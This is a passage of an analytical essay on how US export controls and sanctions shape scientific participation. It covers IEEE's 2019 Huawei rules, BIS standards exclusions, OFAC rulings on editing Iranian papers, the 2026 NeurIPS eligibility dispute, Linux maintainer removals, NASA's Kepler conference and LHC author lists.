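| edit a journal? | Yes, but someone else must take in submissions | Yes, for the same reason |
| receive technical submissions as an officer of an IEEE group? | Only if they are for an open group | Also if the sender means them for publication |
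| join a closed technical discussion? | No | No |
| join a closed meeting about elections or logistics? | Sometimes, but the chair may exclude the employee if technical topics are mixed in | Yes, for the business items |
| receive travel money from IEEE? | Yes | Yes, and food and drink |
| receive a gift such as a mug? | Not if it is made in or sent from the United States | Yes, at an event or by post to the employee's home |

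IEEE's first FAQs also covered independent consultants who had a listed company as a client. They could join a closed technical discussion if the client wasn't paying for it, had no contractual right to the information and didn't receive any. IEEE dropped this answer from the second set. Under the new definition of "LP Employee", a consultant would have had to guess whether a fee for unrelated work counted as direct funding.

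IEEE changed its rules on reviewing and editing because it had begun to sort activities differently. In May it sorted them by whether they were open to the public. Peer review is confidential, so IEEE grouped it with closed committee meetings. By June it was sorting them by whether the information was headed for publication, and a manuscript under review will be published if it is accepted. A closed technical discussion may never lead to a publication, which would explain why IEEE kept the bar on those discussions.

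The regulation already pointed to the second approach. Since June 2016, BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* has included an exclusion for manuscripts sent to journal reviewers. IEEE's May documents quoted the same paragraph's words about organisers of open conferences but left out those about reviewers.

A lawyer could still have worried about rejected papers, which reviewers read but which may never be published. The exclusion covers those too, because it depends on whether the author intended to publish.

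IEEE's caution is understandable, because breaches of the EAR can bring large fines or prison and the people exposed included unpaid volunteers. But it would have been better to ask about reviewers before restricting them, particularly since the wording already in force favoured them.

### IEEE's test for an open meeting

Both sets of FAQs use the same test for an open meeting. Any fee must be reasonably related to the meeting's cost, and the organisers must intend that all interested and technically qualified people can attend. Attendees must also be free to take notes or make another personal record, although the organisers don't have to allow recording. IEEE can set membership criteria for taking part in a group, and the group's meetings can still count as open.

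The rule on notes is more specific than the regulation's phrase "unlimited distribution", and it makes sense as a check on whether distribution really is unlimited. An organiser who admits anyone but forbids notes is trying to control where the information goes next. Under IEEE's test that meeting is closed, however large the audience.

IEEE applied a similar idea to its email lists, counting a list as public if any interested party could join it or if it had a public archive. The same technical message could therefore go to a Huawei engineer through a publicly archived list but not necessarily by private email. In its revised general statement of 2 June, IEEE warned members that technical information sent to an LP Employee's address, including an @ieee.org address, might be subject to the EAR.

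Letting guests take notes would not make the invitation-only workshop in California open, and neither would the Chatham House Rule.

### The employee of an unlisted subsidiary

IEEE distinguishes individual-based participation, in which people represent themselves, from entity-based participation, in which an organisation holds the membership and the vote and sends someone to act for it.

Both sets of FAQs illustrate the difference between individual-based and entity-based activities with an engineer at Company A, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed parent. In an individual-based activity, IEEE does not treat the engineer as an employee of a listed party, so its restrictions don't apply, even in governance and leadership meetings. When the same engineer represents Company A in an entity-based activity, IEEE applies the same restrictions as it does to the parent.

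IEEE's reason is that the parent can take over Company A's membership and direct its position and vote, whether or not it has done so. Export controls concern who receives information, and voting probably matters because a member receives the committee's papers along with its vote. If the parent can become the member whenever it likes, giving unpublished papers to Company A is close to giving them to the parent. In an individual-based activity, the parent has no membership to take over. It can still put pressure on the engineer, and IEEE told employees of such subsidiaries that US law might limit what they could pass on to the parent.

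While BIS's Affiliates Rule is suspended, the listing of Company A's parent does not cover Company A in either kind of activity, provided the two are properly separate. IEEE's restriction on entity-based work therefore goes further than the licence requirement.

Even if the rule returns, it will not cover a company that listed parties control but own less than half of, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*. If Huawei owned 40 percent of a company and could still decide how it voted, the ownership rule would not cover that company, although IEEE's reasoning about votes would suggest restricting it.

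Under the rule, an engineer at a company that Huawei mostly owned would lose the advantage of taking part as an individual, because the Entity List's restrictions would now apply to the engineer's own employer. IEEE had allowed for something similar in May 2019, when it exempted a subsidiary's engineer only if the subsidiary was neither named on the list nor covered by a general description such as "all affiliates".

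None of this helps engineers employed by Huawei itself. They are LP Employees in individual-based activities too, and IEEE's ban on closed technical discussions applies to them.

The terms still confused people years later. After IEEE reissued its guidance in January 2023, an executive committee member of IEEE 802, which writes the Ethernet and Wi-Fi standards, forwarded it to colleagues. Thompson (2023), in *Participation in IEEE Activities by Participants on the BIS Entity List*, replied, "NO 802 PARTICIPANT IS AN ENTITY. We all participate as individuals," and concluded that the guidance didn't apply to them. Under the 2019 FAQs, this was true of engineers at unlisted subsidiaries but not of those at Huawei, although the mistake would rarely matter in a group that does its technical work in open meetings.

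### Why the reversal did not separate scientists from Huawei

IEEE explained that it readmitted Huawei's employees as reviewers because reviewing fits the EAR's exclusion for published information. Information outside the EAR can go to Huawei itself without a licence, so it can also go to Huawei's engineers. IEEE therefore didn't need to decide whether an engineer was legally separate from the company, and it left that question open.

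Under IEEE's guidance, a Huawei engineer's employer still mattered after 2 June whenever the information was neither public nor on its way to being public. She could review an unpublished manuscript about an antenna but could not join a closed technical discussion of the same antenna. If she worked for an unlisted subsidiary instead, and her work was still individual-based, IEEE's restriction on joining that discussion would not apply.

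IEEE's own announcement is the obvious evidence against this reading. The South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process* quotes it as saying that all members, "regardless of employer", could continue to take part in "all of the activities of the IEEE". But the second FAQs, which IEEE issued the same day, kept LP Employees out of closed technical discussions. Moura's letter was worded more carefully and promised all members access to IEEE's "open and public activities". A Huawei engineer who relied on the announcement alone could have attended a meeting that the FAQs barred her from.

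IEEE's decision in June to begin allowing gifts such as mugs is a better objection, because a mug is not published information and the reasoning about manuscripts can't explain the change. By letting staff send a mug to an LP Employee's home, IEEE does seem to have treated the employee as someone who could receive things separately from Huawei. It gave no reason, and the permission is hard to reconcile with BIS's general position that employees share their employer's licence requirement. Perhaps the Commerce Department said something about gifts, or perhaps IEEE's lawyers thought nobody would prosecute over a small gift. IEEE did not extend this separation to technical information, where it would have made a real difference to scientists.

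IEEE's willingness to pay a Huawei employee's travel costs doesn't show that it distinguished the employee from the company. The Entity List doesn't regulate payments, so IEEE could pay an employee's hotel bill under both sets of FAQs. It could also take sponsorship money from Huawei itself. Under Treasury sanctions, IEEE would have had to determine separately whether it could make such payments, and it had already been through a dispute under those rules over Iranian authors.

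An organisation that copied the 2 June decision would therefore learn which information it could share with a listed company's scientists, but it would have no grounds to tell its lawyers that the employer's listing does not apply to a scientist invited as an individual.

### Commerce's rules for standards bodies

Journal publishing was simple to settle because the regulation already contained the exclusion, but the government took five more years to settle standards work. Companies write technical standards together so that, for example, one maker's phone works on another maker's network. They usually publish the finished standard, but they may share unpublished technology in closed meetings while writing it.

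The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) anticipated part of the problem. On 20 May 2019, four days after the listing, it issued a temporary general licence that let companies work with Huawei as necessary to develop standards for 5G mobile networks. In August it removed that permission, saying that the existing rules were sufficient. Its *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities in the Standards Setting or Development* explained that participants needed a licence if they disclosed technology that was covered by the EAR and not available to the public. The prohibited examples included disclosures in closed study groups, committee sessions by video, emails and private document stores. This was close to IEEE's rule on closed technical discussions, and it meant that a lot of ordinary standards work needed a licence. BIS later withdrew the opinion.

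The controls limited what participants could disclose to Huawei, so they did more to silence American companies than to keep Huawei out. According to BIS, American firms stopped sharing information in international standards bodies because listed companies participated. Standards bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. Organisers often couldn't check for listed companies because participants' company affiliations were generally unknown.

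In June 2020 BIS allowed companies to release low-sensitivity technology to Huawei and its listed affiliates without a licence if the purpose was to help develop a standard in a recognised type of standards organisation. The 22 relevant comments on the rule were generally in favour, but most pointed out that it did not cover other listed companies. An American engineer could now answer a question from Huawei but still had to consider whether anyone from another listed company was present.

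BIS's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (September 2022) extended the permission to the whole list and made it depend on what participants were doing instead of what kind of organisation was meeting. Participants had to be working on a standard they intended to publish, and they could release only low-sensitivity technology and software or certain items for encryption. A one-to-one conversation between engineers about something unrelated to the standard could still require a licence.

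The permission didn't settle the matter either, since it applied only to Entity List entries based on one section of the EAR. Since June 2020, BIS had added more than 400 entities whose licence requirements referred to other sections. One organisation told BIS that its legal department would probably forbid it to attend any meeting where a listed party might be present. Another commenter warned that listed companies shut out of standards work might not disclose security flaws they found.

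In July 2024 BIS went further and removed qualifying releases from the EAR altogether, creating the current exclusion for standards work. The exclusion, set out in BIS's *Patents and standards-related activity*, has no conditions about who attends or who employs them. An amendment that October added some spacecraft technology and software.

BIS thus did what IEEE had done with peer review and decided which information the controls should leave alone. IEEE talked about the free exchange of scholarly work, while BIS argued that losing American leadership in standards threatened national security more than sharing some low-level technology with listed companies. Neither argument depends on Huawei's engineers being independent of Huawei. An American engineer can now explain an unpublished, low-sensitivity design to a Huawei engineer while their committee works on a standard it means to publish.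 The American may need a licence again if they move on to an unrelated product that the American company is keeping secret.

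## Peer review as a sanctioned service, from Iran to NeurIPS 2026

When IEEE let Huawei's engineers back into peer review in 2019, it was applying rules about what the engineers might learn. Treasury sanctions instead forbid services to a blocked party and, under the strictest programmes, to a whole country, so a journal has to consider who benefits when its staff and volunteers improve a paper. An American editor who corrects the English in a manuscript from Tehran reveals no technology, but may still be providing the author with a service that the embargo on Iran forbids.

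### Editing an Iranian manuscript

After a bank refused in 2001 to transfer IEEE's money to Tehran for an engineering conference, IEEE asked OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, to interpret the law, according to PEN America's *U.S. Embargo Extended to Editing Articles*. OFAC replied about journals on 30 September 2003. In a passage quoted by Suber (2003), it said that Americans who reordered an Iranian author's sentences, corrected the grammar or replaced "inappropriate words" might create a "substantively altered or enhanced product", for which they would need a licence.

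American publishers needed no licence to have Iranian papers peer reviewed, according to Science's *U.S. License Needed to Edit Iranian Papers* (2003). A reviewer could therefore point out an error in the main result, but a copy editor needed a licence even to correct the grammar. The American Historical Association noted that publishers could also accept camera-ready copy, meaning pages the author had already laid out for printing.

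OFAC reached this position despite the Berman Amendment of 1988, which denied the president power to regulate trade in "information or informational materials". OFAC argued that the exemption covered only works that already existed in full, and that substantive editing turned them into something new. Representative Howard Berman, who wrote the amendment, told OFAC that this reading was "patently absurd". OFAC's Richard Newcomb defended the reading as a technical interpretation of how Congress wanted embargoes to work.

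OFAC retreated on 2 April 2004, after meeting IEEE's representatives that March. In its letter, OFAC (2004) described how IEEE's reviewers send comments to the editors, who pass them on to the author, who decides what to do about them. A reviewer may ask for more data or point out a flawed equation but does not rewrite the paper, so OFAC concluded that reviewing was not a prohibited service. It also exempted copy editing as a necessary part of publishing an article. It still prohibited collaboration that amounted to "co-authorship or the equivalent thereof".

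In July 2004, OFAC told newspapers that they could edit opinion pieces from embargoed countries for clarity and house standards (OFAC, 2004). That December, in its *Cuban Assets Control Regulations; Sudanese Sanctions Regulations; Iranian Transactions Regulations*, it issued general licences that also allow substantive editing and collaboration on new work. General licences are standing permissions that nobody has to apply for.

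| Work on an Iranian professor's paper | September 2003 | April 2004 | Since December 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers comment and the author revises | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Journal staff correct the grammar | Needs a licence | Allowed | Allowed |
| An American scholar helps to write it | Needs a licence | Needs a licence | Allowed under the general licence |

### Professors and government employees

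The Iranian publishing licence does not apply if the Government of Iran is a party to the transaction. The current text of *Authorized transactions necessary and ordinarily incident to publishing*, in the eCFR, counts government agencies and anyone acting on the government's behalf in that transaction as part of the government, but excludes "any academic and research institutions and their personnel".

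The exception for academics matters a great deal in Iran, where the state runs many universities. A professor at the University of Tehran can work with an American editor, but a geologist at a ministry may be unable to. OFAC based this distinction on the type of institution and did not require proof that the professor was more independent than the geologist.

OFAC's wording may not cover the geologist either. It covers people who act for the government "with respect to the transactions" and doesn't mention employees. The Cuban licence in the same document expressly includes employees of the Ministry of Justice, so OFAC could have named Iranian employees if it had wanted to cover all of them. A ministry geologist who writes about medieval poetry at weekends is probably not acting for the ministry.

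Publishers applied a simpler test. On 30 April 2013 Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, asked its US editors and reviewers not to handle manuscripts with any co-author employed by the Iranian government, according to EASE's *Is there an apartheid in science publishing?* (2013). HuffPost (2013) reported that the instruction also applied to US citizens living abroad and to Iranian authors with posts at both a university and a government body. A professor who also advised a ministry therefore lost the protection the licence gives university staff.

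Taylor & Francis took the same approach. A letter in Times Higher Education reported that both publishers had told their British editors not to send such papers to American reviewers, and complained that nobody seemed to have consulted the editors. It described the rule as recent, but OFAC had excluded the Iranian government from the licence since 2004. OFAC reissued its Iran regulations in October 2012, which may have prompted publishers to look at them again.

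The publishers may have refused more than the law required. The licence applies only to activities that are "not exempt", and in 2004 OFAC had said that ordinary peer review and copy editing were exempt. If so, a journal didn't need the licence to review the geologist's paper, and it didn't matter that the licence excluded the government. Elsevier had some reason for caution, since publishers also market what they print and sometimes edit it heavily.

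EASE summarises an objection by Farrokh Habibzadeh, who wrote in The Lancet that publishing an Iranian article moves information out of Iran, whereas the embargo should stop goods and technical information going in. This argument is persuasive for printing a finished article but weaker for peer review, because the reviewer's advice goes back to the author.

Elsevier eventually asked OFAC, and the answer led to OFAC's *Guidance on Certain Publishing Activities* (2016), which addresses when an individual acts on behalf of a sanctioned government in a publishing transaction. In its standard author agreement, Elsevier has asked authors living in Iran, Cuba or Syria to confirm that they prepared the article in a personal, academic or research capacity and not for their government. A statement of capacity can therefore have a legal use in publishing that a similar statement by an employee of a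 listed university doesn't have under the EAR.

### The NeurIPS handbook of March 2026

A foundation in California runs the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most important annual AI conferences. The conference received more than 21,500 papers in 2025. On 23 March 2026 the foundation published a handbook for that year's conference in Sydney. According to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), the foundation wrote that it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned entities.

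It also included a link, which caused most of the trouble. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reported that the link led to OFAC's sanctions search tool, which covers more restrictions than NeurIPS has to enforce. The tool searches the SDN list and several narrower Treasury lists, including one of Chinese companies whose shares Americans may not trade. Authors who followed the link could find AI companies such as Megvii and CloudWalk, as The Wire China noted, and conclude that NeurIPS would refuse papers from those companies. Huawei and SenseTime also seemed to be barred.

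All four companies are also on the Entity List, so many readers took the rule to be a ban on Entity List institutions. Neither a ban on buying a company's shares nor the Entity List prevents an American conference from reviewing that company's papers for publication.

Press reports added to the confusion. Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, described the rule as covering the SDN list and gave a figure of about 873 Chinese entities. But Baptista, reporting for Reuters, wrote that earlier NeurIPS restrictions had applied only to SDNs and that the handbook had expanded them, so a ban on SDNs alone would not have been new.

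The China Computer Federation, which had suspended ties with part of IEEE over Huawei in 2019, objected on 25 March. It called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and to stop reviewing for it. Caixin Global reported that two Tencent researchers turned down senior roles at the conference.

Researchers outside China also objected. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review for NeurIPS despite having no connection to a listed institution or a sanctioned country. Anthony Zador, an American neuroscientist, told The Transmitter that the policy as first worded would have been "pointless and self-destructive".

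The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation for technology professionals, condemned NeurIPS on 26 March for bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges". The next day CAST stopped accepting applications for funding to attend the conference and said it would support attendance at other meetings instead.

Soon afterwards NeurIPS reversed the policy. It said that a miscommunication with its lawyers had caused the error, that the restriction applied only to SDNs, and that "the responsibility for that error is ours as an organization". This explanation is plausible because linking to the wrong Treasury page is an easy mistake and NeurIPS had previously applied the narrower rule. The threat of losing Chinese authors and reviewers probably explains why it corrected the mistake within four days. China had overtaken the United States in papers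 presented at the 2025 conference.

### What happened to submissions

The Wire China reported after the apology that CAST still refused to count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 as academic achievements when assessing scientists. This could matter more than NeurIPS's rule did to scientists who need publications to win a post or a grant.

Before the May deadline, Chinese scientists openly debated whether to submit papers. One researcher told The Wire China that the choice was difficult because the co-authors worked in different regions and for different institutions and companies. A former NeurIPS area chair (a senior member of the reviewing team) said that many peers had decided not to submit, fearing that others in China would see it as "politically incorrect". These two anonymous accounts predate the deadline and can't show how many people stayed away.

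NeurIPS does not appear to have published a count of 2026 papers by country, but it has published figures for workshops, which are smaller meetings that researchers propose and run within the conference. NeurIPS (2026) reported 477 workshop proposals, a "significant increase" on 2025, and accepted 102. The increase suggests that the dispute did not damage interest in the conference as a whole. It is poor evidence about the Chinese boycott, because growth elsewhere could hide a fall in Chinese participation, and proposing a workshop is a different decision from submitting a paper.

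Attendance is still unknown. The conference is due to open in Sydney on 6 December, with official satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris from 9 December (NeurIPS, 2026). Even the final number will be hard to interpret, since Chinese scientists may stay away because of visas, travel costs or the choice of three sites. A useful comparison would need data on authors' employers in both 2025 and 2026.

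Iranian authors face a separate problem because OFAC suspended its general licence for services related to conferences in the United States or third countries on 24 August, as announced in its *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2026). It also suspended a licence for academic exchanges that day. According to the notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *September 10, 2026* (2026), OFAC's default since then has been to refuse individual applications involving Iran, with exceptions for cases such as risk to life.

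OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) does not suspend the publishing licence. An American organiser can therefore still edit and publish a Tehran professor's paper, but can no longer rely on a general licence to host the professor at a conference to present it. An American foundation would have the same problem if it held the meeting in Sydney, because the suspended licence also covered conferences abroad.

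### What "affiliated" covers

The revised rule, on NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* page, is much narrower than the 23 March version and lets Huawei's researchers submit. But NeurIPS still refuses papers from any SDN and from any person or institution that it "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN".

The page has some basic errors. It places OFAC in the State Department, although OFAC belongs to the Treasury, and says NeurIPS will consider authors whom the State Department has "categorized as 'Non-SDN'". Neither department certifies people in this way. NeurIPS probably means that it accepts papers from parties on the Treasury's narrower lists, which the Treasury calls "non-SDN" lists. A later version of the handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) still sends authors to "U.S. State Department Guidelines". NeurIPS had just apologised for linking to the wrong list and could have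 checked which department publishes the right one.

The more serious doubt is whether US law strictly prohibits providing peer review, editing and publishing to SDNs, as NeurIPS stated. In 2004 OFAC told IEEE that its peer review and copy editing were exempt, even for "an author with whom transactions are otherwise prohibited", which appears to describe a blocked author. NeurIPS also does less to a manuscript than IEEE did, because authors submit a formatted PDF and prepare the camera-ready version themselves. Even in 2003 OFAC would have allowed NeurIPS to do most of this work for an Iranian author.

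OFAC's letter is limited guidance because it is 22 years old and was a reply to one organisation about embargoes on countries. OFAC puts some people on the SDN list under laws that may not contain the Berman exemption. A conference also provides registration, a chance to present and sometimes prizes, as well as publication. NeurIPS's lawyers may have good grounds for refusing SDNs, but "strictly prohibited" probably overstates the law on reviewing their papers.

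Extending the refusal to everyone "affiliated" with an SDN is harder to justify. OFAC does not automatically block an SDN's employees. Its ownership rule applies only to entities at least half owned by blocked persons, so it does not cover employees. Acting "for or on behalf of" a blocked person is also one of OFAC's usual grounds for adding someone to a sanctions list. That ground would be unnecessary if everyone who worked for an SDN were already blocked.

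The law can still apply to an employee's paper if the employer is the real participant. OFAC says sanctions generally prohibit transactions that involve a blocked person "directly or indirectly". If a blocked company assigns the research, owns the results and pays the registration fee, it is hard to describe the submission as the employee's personal activity. That would justify refusing at least the services outside the publishing exemption.

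In an answer about Russian sanctions, OFAC (2018) said that a US person may not stay employed by a blocked company without authorisation. A Russian citizen working in Moscow is not a US person, so that prohibition does not apply to them.

The US government put the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech), a research university in Moscow, on the SDN list in August 2022. The word "affiliated" allows NeurIPS to refuse researchers with very different ties to the institute. A professor who submits the laboratory's work under Skoltech's name is plausibly acting for the institute. A doctoral student who writes a theory paper alone is a less obvious case. A mathematician in Paris who has an unpaid visiting title at Skoltech, and writes with French colleagues and French funding, provides the institute with almost nothing.

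NeurIPS also has the information to do so. Its later handbook requires authors and reviewers to keep their affiliations up to date in their public profiles on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions, including sabbaticals and consulting that takes up 20 percent of their time. NeurIPS collects these details to stop people from reviewing their colleagues, but they could also give it grounds to believe that someone is affiliated with an SDN. The handbook does not let authors remove a co-author after the abstract deadline, so if NeurIPS noticed one person's visiting title at an SDN after that date, the whole paper could be at risk.

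A rule that refused submissions "by or on behalf of" an SDN would follow the law more closely. NeurIPS could ask authors with a listed employer whether that employer had assigned or paid for the work, much as Elsevier asks authors in what capacity they wrote. Some authors would give false answers, but authors can already evade the current rule by leaving an affiliation off their profile.

### The Linux maintainers

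Volunteers and company engineers review one another's work on Linux, the operating system kernel that runs most of the world's servers. Its maintainers check and accept changes to particular parts of the code. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, removed about a dozen maintainers from the project's official list, most of them with Russian email addresses. He cited unspecified "compliance requirements" and said they could return if they provided sufficient documentation.

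James Bottomley, another senior developer, later apologised for how the project had handled the removals and explained the lawyers' advice. Under that advice, people could not be on the maintainers' list if their employer was an SDN, was subject to an OFAC sanctions programme, or belonged to a company that was. The documentation was meant to show that the person had no such employer.

This rule depended on employment, which is clearer than affiliation, and it gave people a way to return. The project applied it less well at first. At least two of the deleted addresses were on mail.ru, a public email service, so they didn't show where their owners worked, and the project had apparently acted before it knew who employed them. It also published the deletions before explaining them, so other contributors had to guess whether nationality was the real criterion.

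Export controls do not easily explain the Linux case, because anyone can download the kernel's code. As in the Iranian cases, the legal worry was that Americans might be providing a service to a blocked company by working with its engineers. Removing a maintainer does not stop their employer from using Linux, and it can leave part of the code without the person who knows it best.

### Why scientific bodies go further than the law

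Over-compliance means refusing more than the law requires in order to be safe. In Physics World's *Pressures and constraints on Iranian research*, an Iranian physicist described two colleagues at the University of Tehran who had submitted papers to a European journal. The editors said they could not find referees, and some referees had apparently refused because of where the two worked. Yet both were university staff, whom the American licence expressly protects. The article is a personal account and can't show how common such refusals were.

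The incentives favour refusal. OFAC can fine an organisation that did not know it was dealing with a blocked party, while an organisation that wrongly rejects an author usually faces no penalty. The author may never find out why the paper was rejected. A computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". The consequences for NeurIPS were unusually serious because the people it mistakenly excluded had colleagues who could withdraw thousands of hours of reviewing, which Iranian authors in 2013 had far less power to do.

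But over-compliance is avoidable. After OFAC's 2003 letter, most American publishers maintained that the government had no power over editing, according to Physics Today's *US government backs off from imposing restrictions on publishers*. Only a few introduced restrictions like IEEE's. The American Chemical Society decided it had good legal grounds to challenge the ruling, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013). The same article criticised IEEE for seeking relief for its profitable journals while its members in Iran went without a local section or ordinary member services.

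A blanket review can also exclude people where there is no formal ban. After the suspensions of August 2026, the University of California's *OFAC Suspends Key Iran-Related Authorizations Affecting Academic Activities* (2026) told staff to send all activities involving Iran, Iranian institutions or people located there to an export control officer. The alert warns that a licence, if needed, can take three months to a year or longer. The review is sensible for a university with a lot to lose, but a professor who wants an Iranian colleague's comments on a draft may decide not to bother.

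Critics of NeurIPS proposed moving its foundation outside the United States. Changing only the venue would have achieved little, since the rule applied even to a conference in Sydney. A foreign foundation would have more freedom, but American reviewers and editors would still have to obey OFAC, as Elsevier's instruction to US citizens abroad shows.

Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born physicist at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS could at least say whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption and whether OFAC had refused. IEEE's experience suggests that asking is worthwhile but risky. Its first question to OFAC led to the ban on editing, and it took another six months and a face-to-face meeting to get the permission that most publishers had assumed they already had.

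## What taking part in a personal capacity means

Elsevier asks some authors to confirm that they wrote in a personal capacity, and the hosts of the Californian workshop could print the same words on the professor's invitation. The phrase might mean that the professor does not represent the laboratory, or that nothing the professor says will bind it. Or it might mean only that the programme will leave out the laboratory's name or print it "for identification only". Any of these can be true without the others, although people often assume that they go together.

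Whether someone represents an employer depends on who sent them and with what instructions. A delegate sent to present a university's official view represents the university, but can't bind it if the governing board keeps the power to make agreements. Senior people may be able to bind an employer even when they aren't representing it. For example, the chief executive of an AI company might attend as a private guest, with no instructions from the board, and promise over dinner that the company will share its safety tests. In many legal systems, a court can hold a company to a promise if the company gave outsiders good reason to think the speaker had the authority to make it. The words "personal capacity" on the invitation would help the company argue that outsiders had no such reason, but they might not be enough.

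Leaving out the employer's name changes neither of these things, since an official with written orders can wear a badge that shows only a name. Printing the employer's name doesn't make someone a representative either. In October 2013, nine astronomers listed their employers next to their own names when they signed a protest about a NASA conference (SpaceRef, *Second Kepler Science Conference Statement from the Science Organizing Committee*, 2013). One of them worked at Harvard, but the protest was not a complaint from Harvard. The organisers couldn't reach their NASA colleagues during a government shutdown, so they added that the absence of a NASA employee's name meant neither support nor objection.

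### The Kepler conference of 2013

The astronomers were objecting to NASA's decision in September to turn away six Chinese colleagues who had registered for the Second Kepler Science Conference, a meeting about planets around other stars. NASA's Ames Research Center in California was due to host it that November. Ames told applicants by email that federal law forbade it to host any Chinese citizen at a NASA facility, including those who already worked in the United States. One of the six, Ji Wang, was a postdoctoral researcher at Yale, according to Physics World's *Astronomers call off boycott of NASA conference*.

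Wang's supervisor, Debra Fischer, withdrew her whole team from the meeting. She argued that the meeting had nothing to do with national defence and that all the data were public, according to Asian Scientist's *US Astronomers Skip NASA Meeting To Protest China Exclusion* (2013). Geoff Marcy, a prominent exoplanet researcher at Berkeley, said he would stay away too.

In their protest statement, the organisers blamed the law for the exclusion and called its consequences "deplorable". Frank Wolf, the Virginia congressman who had written the law, said Ames had misread it. In *Text of October 2013 Wolf Letter to Bolden Regarding Chinese Nationals*, Wolf (2013) told NASA's administrator on 8 October that the law mainly restricted bilateral dealings with the Chinese government and Chinese-owned companies. He wrote that it "places no restrictions on activities involving individual Chinese nationals"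 unless they are acting as official representatives of their government.

Two days later the administrator replied in *Text of Bolden Response to Wolf Letter Re Chinese Participation* (Bolden, 2013). He blamed mid-level managers at Ames who had acted without consulting headquarters, and promised to let the scientists reapply if the rules allowed. The boycott collapsed after the shutdown ended and NASA wrote to the six. *Chinese no longer banned from NASA astronomy meet* (Sheridan, 2013) reports that NASA told them it had reversed the decision and was reviewing their paperwork for clearance.

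The managers seem to have confused a law about representatives with a temporary policy about citizens. That March, Bolden had stopped issuing new credentials to people from certain countries after the arrest of a Chinese contractor who had worked at another NASA centre. *Ban on US–China space-program ties means missed opportunities for NASA* (Physics Today, 2013) reports that the people running the conference wrongly believed this policy was still in force.

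A postdoc at Yale easily passed Wolf's test. It would have been harder to apply to a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is a state body, because Wolf did not explain what makes someone an official representative, and the case never settled the question. A narrow reading would exclude a state-employed astronomer who presents her own results, but a broad one might include anyone whose ministry approved the trip.

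The law is still in force. In January 2026 the US Congress again barred NASA from hosting "official Chinese visitors" at its facilities and, in a separate clause, from collaborating bilaterally with China or any Chinese-owned company. NASA can make exceptions if it consults the FBI and certifies to Congress 30 days ahead that the activity carries no security risk and involves no known human rights violators.

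For grants, NASA considers a person's employer, not whether the person is acting as an official. NASA's *PRC FAQ for ROSES*, a guide for research funding applicants, says the restriction covers people affiliated with Chinese institutions, whatever their citizenship. Caltech's *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL* says this includes an American citizen who works for a Chinese state institution.

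Other NASA-related restrictions use different tests, based on location or nationality. The Space Telescope Science Institute, which runs the Hubble telescope's science programme, blocks users in China from some of its computing platforms whatever their nationality, but does not block Chinese citizens working elsewhere (STScI, 2026). But in September 2025 NASA restricted Chinese nationals' access to its buildings and networks, even if they had valid American visas, according to SpaceDaily's *NASA blocks Chinese citizens from working on space programs* (2025). AIP's *The Week of Sept. 15, 2025* (2025) reports, citing anonymous sources, that NASA also kept them out of meetings.

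| Rule | What matters | Chinese postdoc employed only by Yale | American professor employed and living in Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf's reading of his law in 2013 | Acting as an official representative | May attend | May attend unless representing the Chinese government |
| NASA's rule for grants | Affiliation with a Chinese institution | May work on the project | May not join a bilateral project |
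| The telescope institute's platform block | Being in China | May log in | May not log in |
| NASA's access restrictions of September 2025 | Chinese nationality | Restricted | Not restricted by nationality |

Someone in Ji Wang's position could therefore satisfy Wolf's test and still be unable to enter the building.

Universities also disagree about people with two employers. Caltech says that a co-investigator with posts at a Chinese and a non-Chinese university may join a NASA proposal under the non-Chinese affiliation. But it does not let a visiting postdoc who also holds a post at a Chinese university work on a NASA project. Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates* excludes anyone with a Chinese affiliation from NASA-funded activities. Under Caltech's rule for co-investigators, whether someone can take part may depend on which affiliation they list, even though their knowledge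 is the same either way.

### Author lists at the Large Hadron Collider

Four large collaborations run the main experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Their papers list physicists by institute. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the collaborations put their publications on hold while members argued about how to list colleagues at Russian institutes, as Albrecht and colleagues recount in *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (2023).

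The collaborations settled the matter in February 2023, after their boards voted on three options. *Author list in publications*, a set of slides by Parsamyan and Tessarotto (2023), sets out the winning proposal. Authors at Russian or Belarusian institutes would still sign with their names and, if they had one, their ORCID, a permanent number that identifies a researcher. The phrase "affiliated with an institute covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN" would replace the name of their institute. For staff of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international organisation in Dubna, near Moscow, the phrase would have "an international laboratory" instead of "an institute".

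The journal would receive a complete, non-public list of institutes for data analysis and as a historical record. The papers' acknowledgements would omit Russian and Belarusian funding agencies and JINR, but the experiment's management would certify their contribution to anyone who asked.

This let the collaborations publish again without taking authorship away from people who had done the work. The physicists did not have to renounce their employers, and nobody had to decide whether the physicists represented those employers.

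Belle II, a particle physics experiment in Japan, instead dropped every author's institute from its papers, Russian or not. *Science4Peace in difficult times* (Van Mechelen, 2023) notes that Belle II's papers still list the funders, with a disclaimer that the acknowledgements do not endorse statements by any institute, funding agency or government. Allen Caldwell, a spokesperson for a CERN experiment, doubted that this would last and told Research Professional News that many people thought the institutions would insist on seeing their names in print (*A physics experiment in Japan is allowing Russian co-authorship*).

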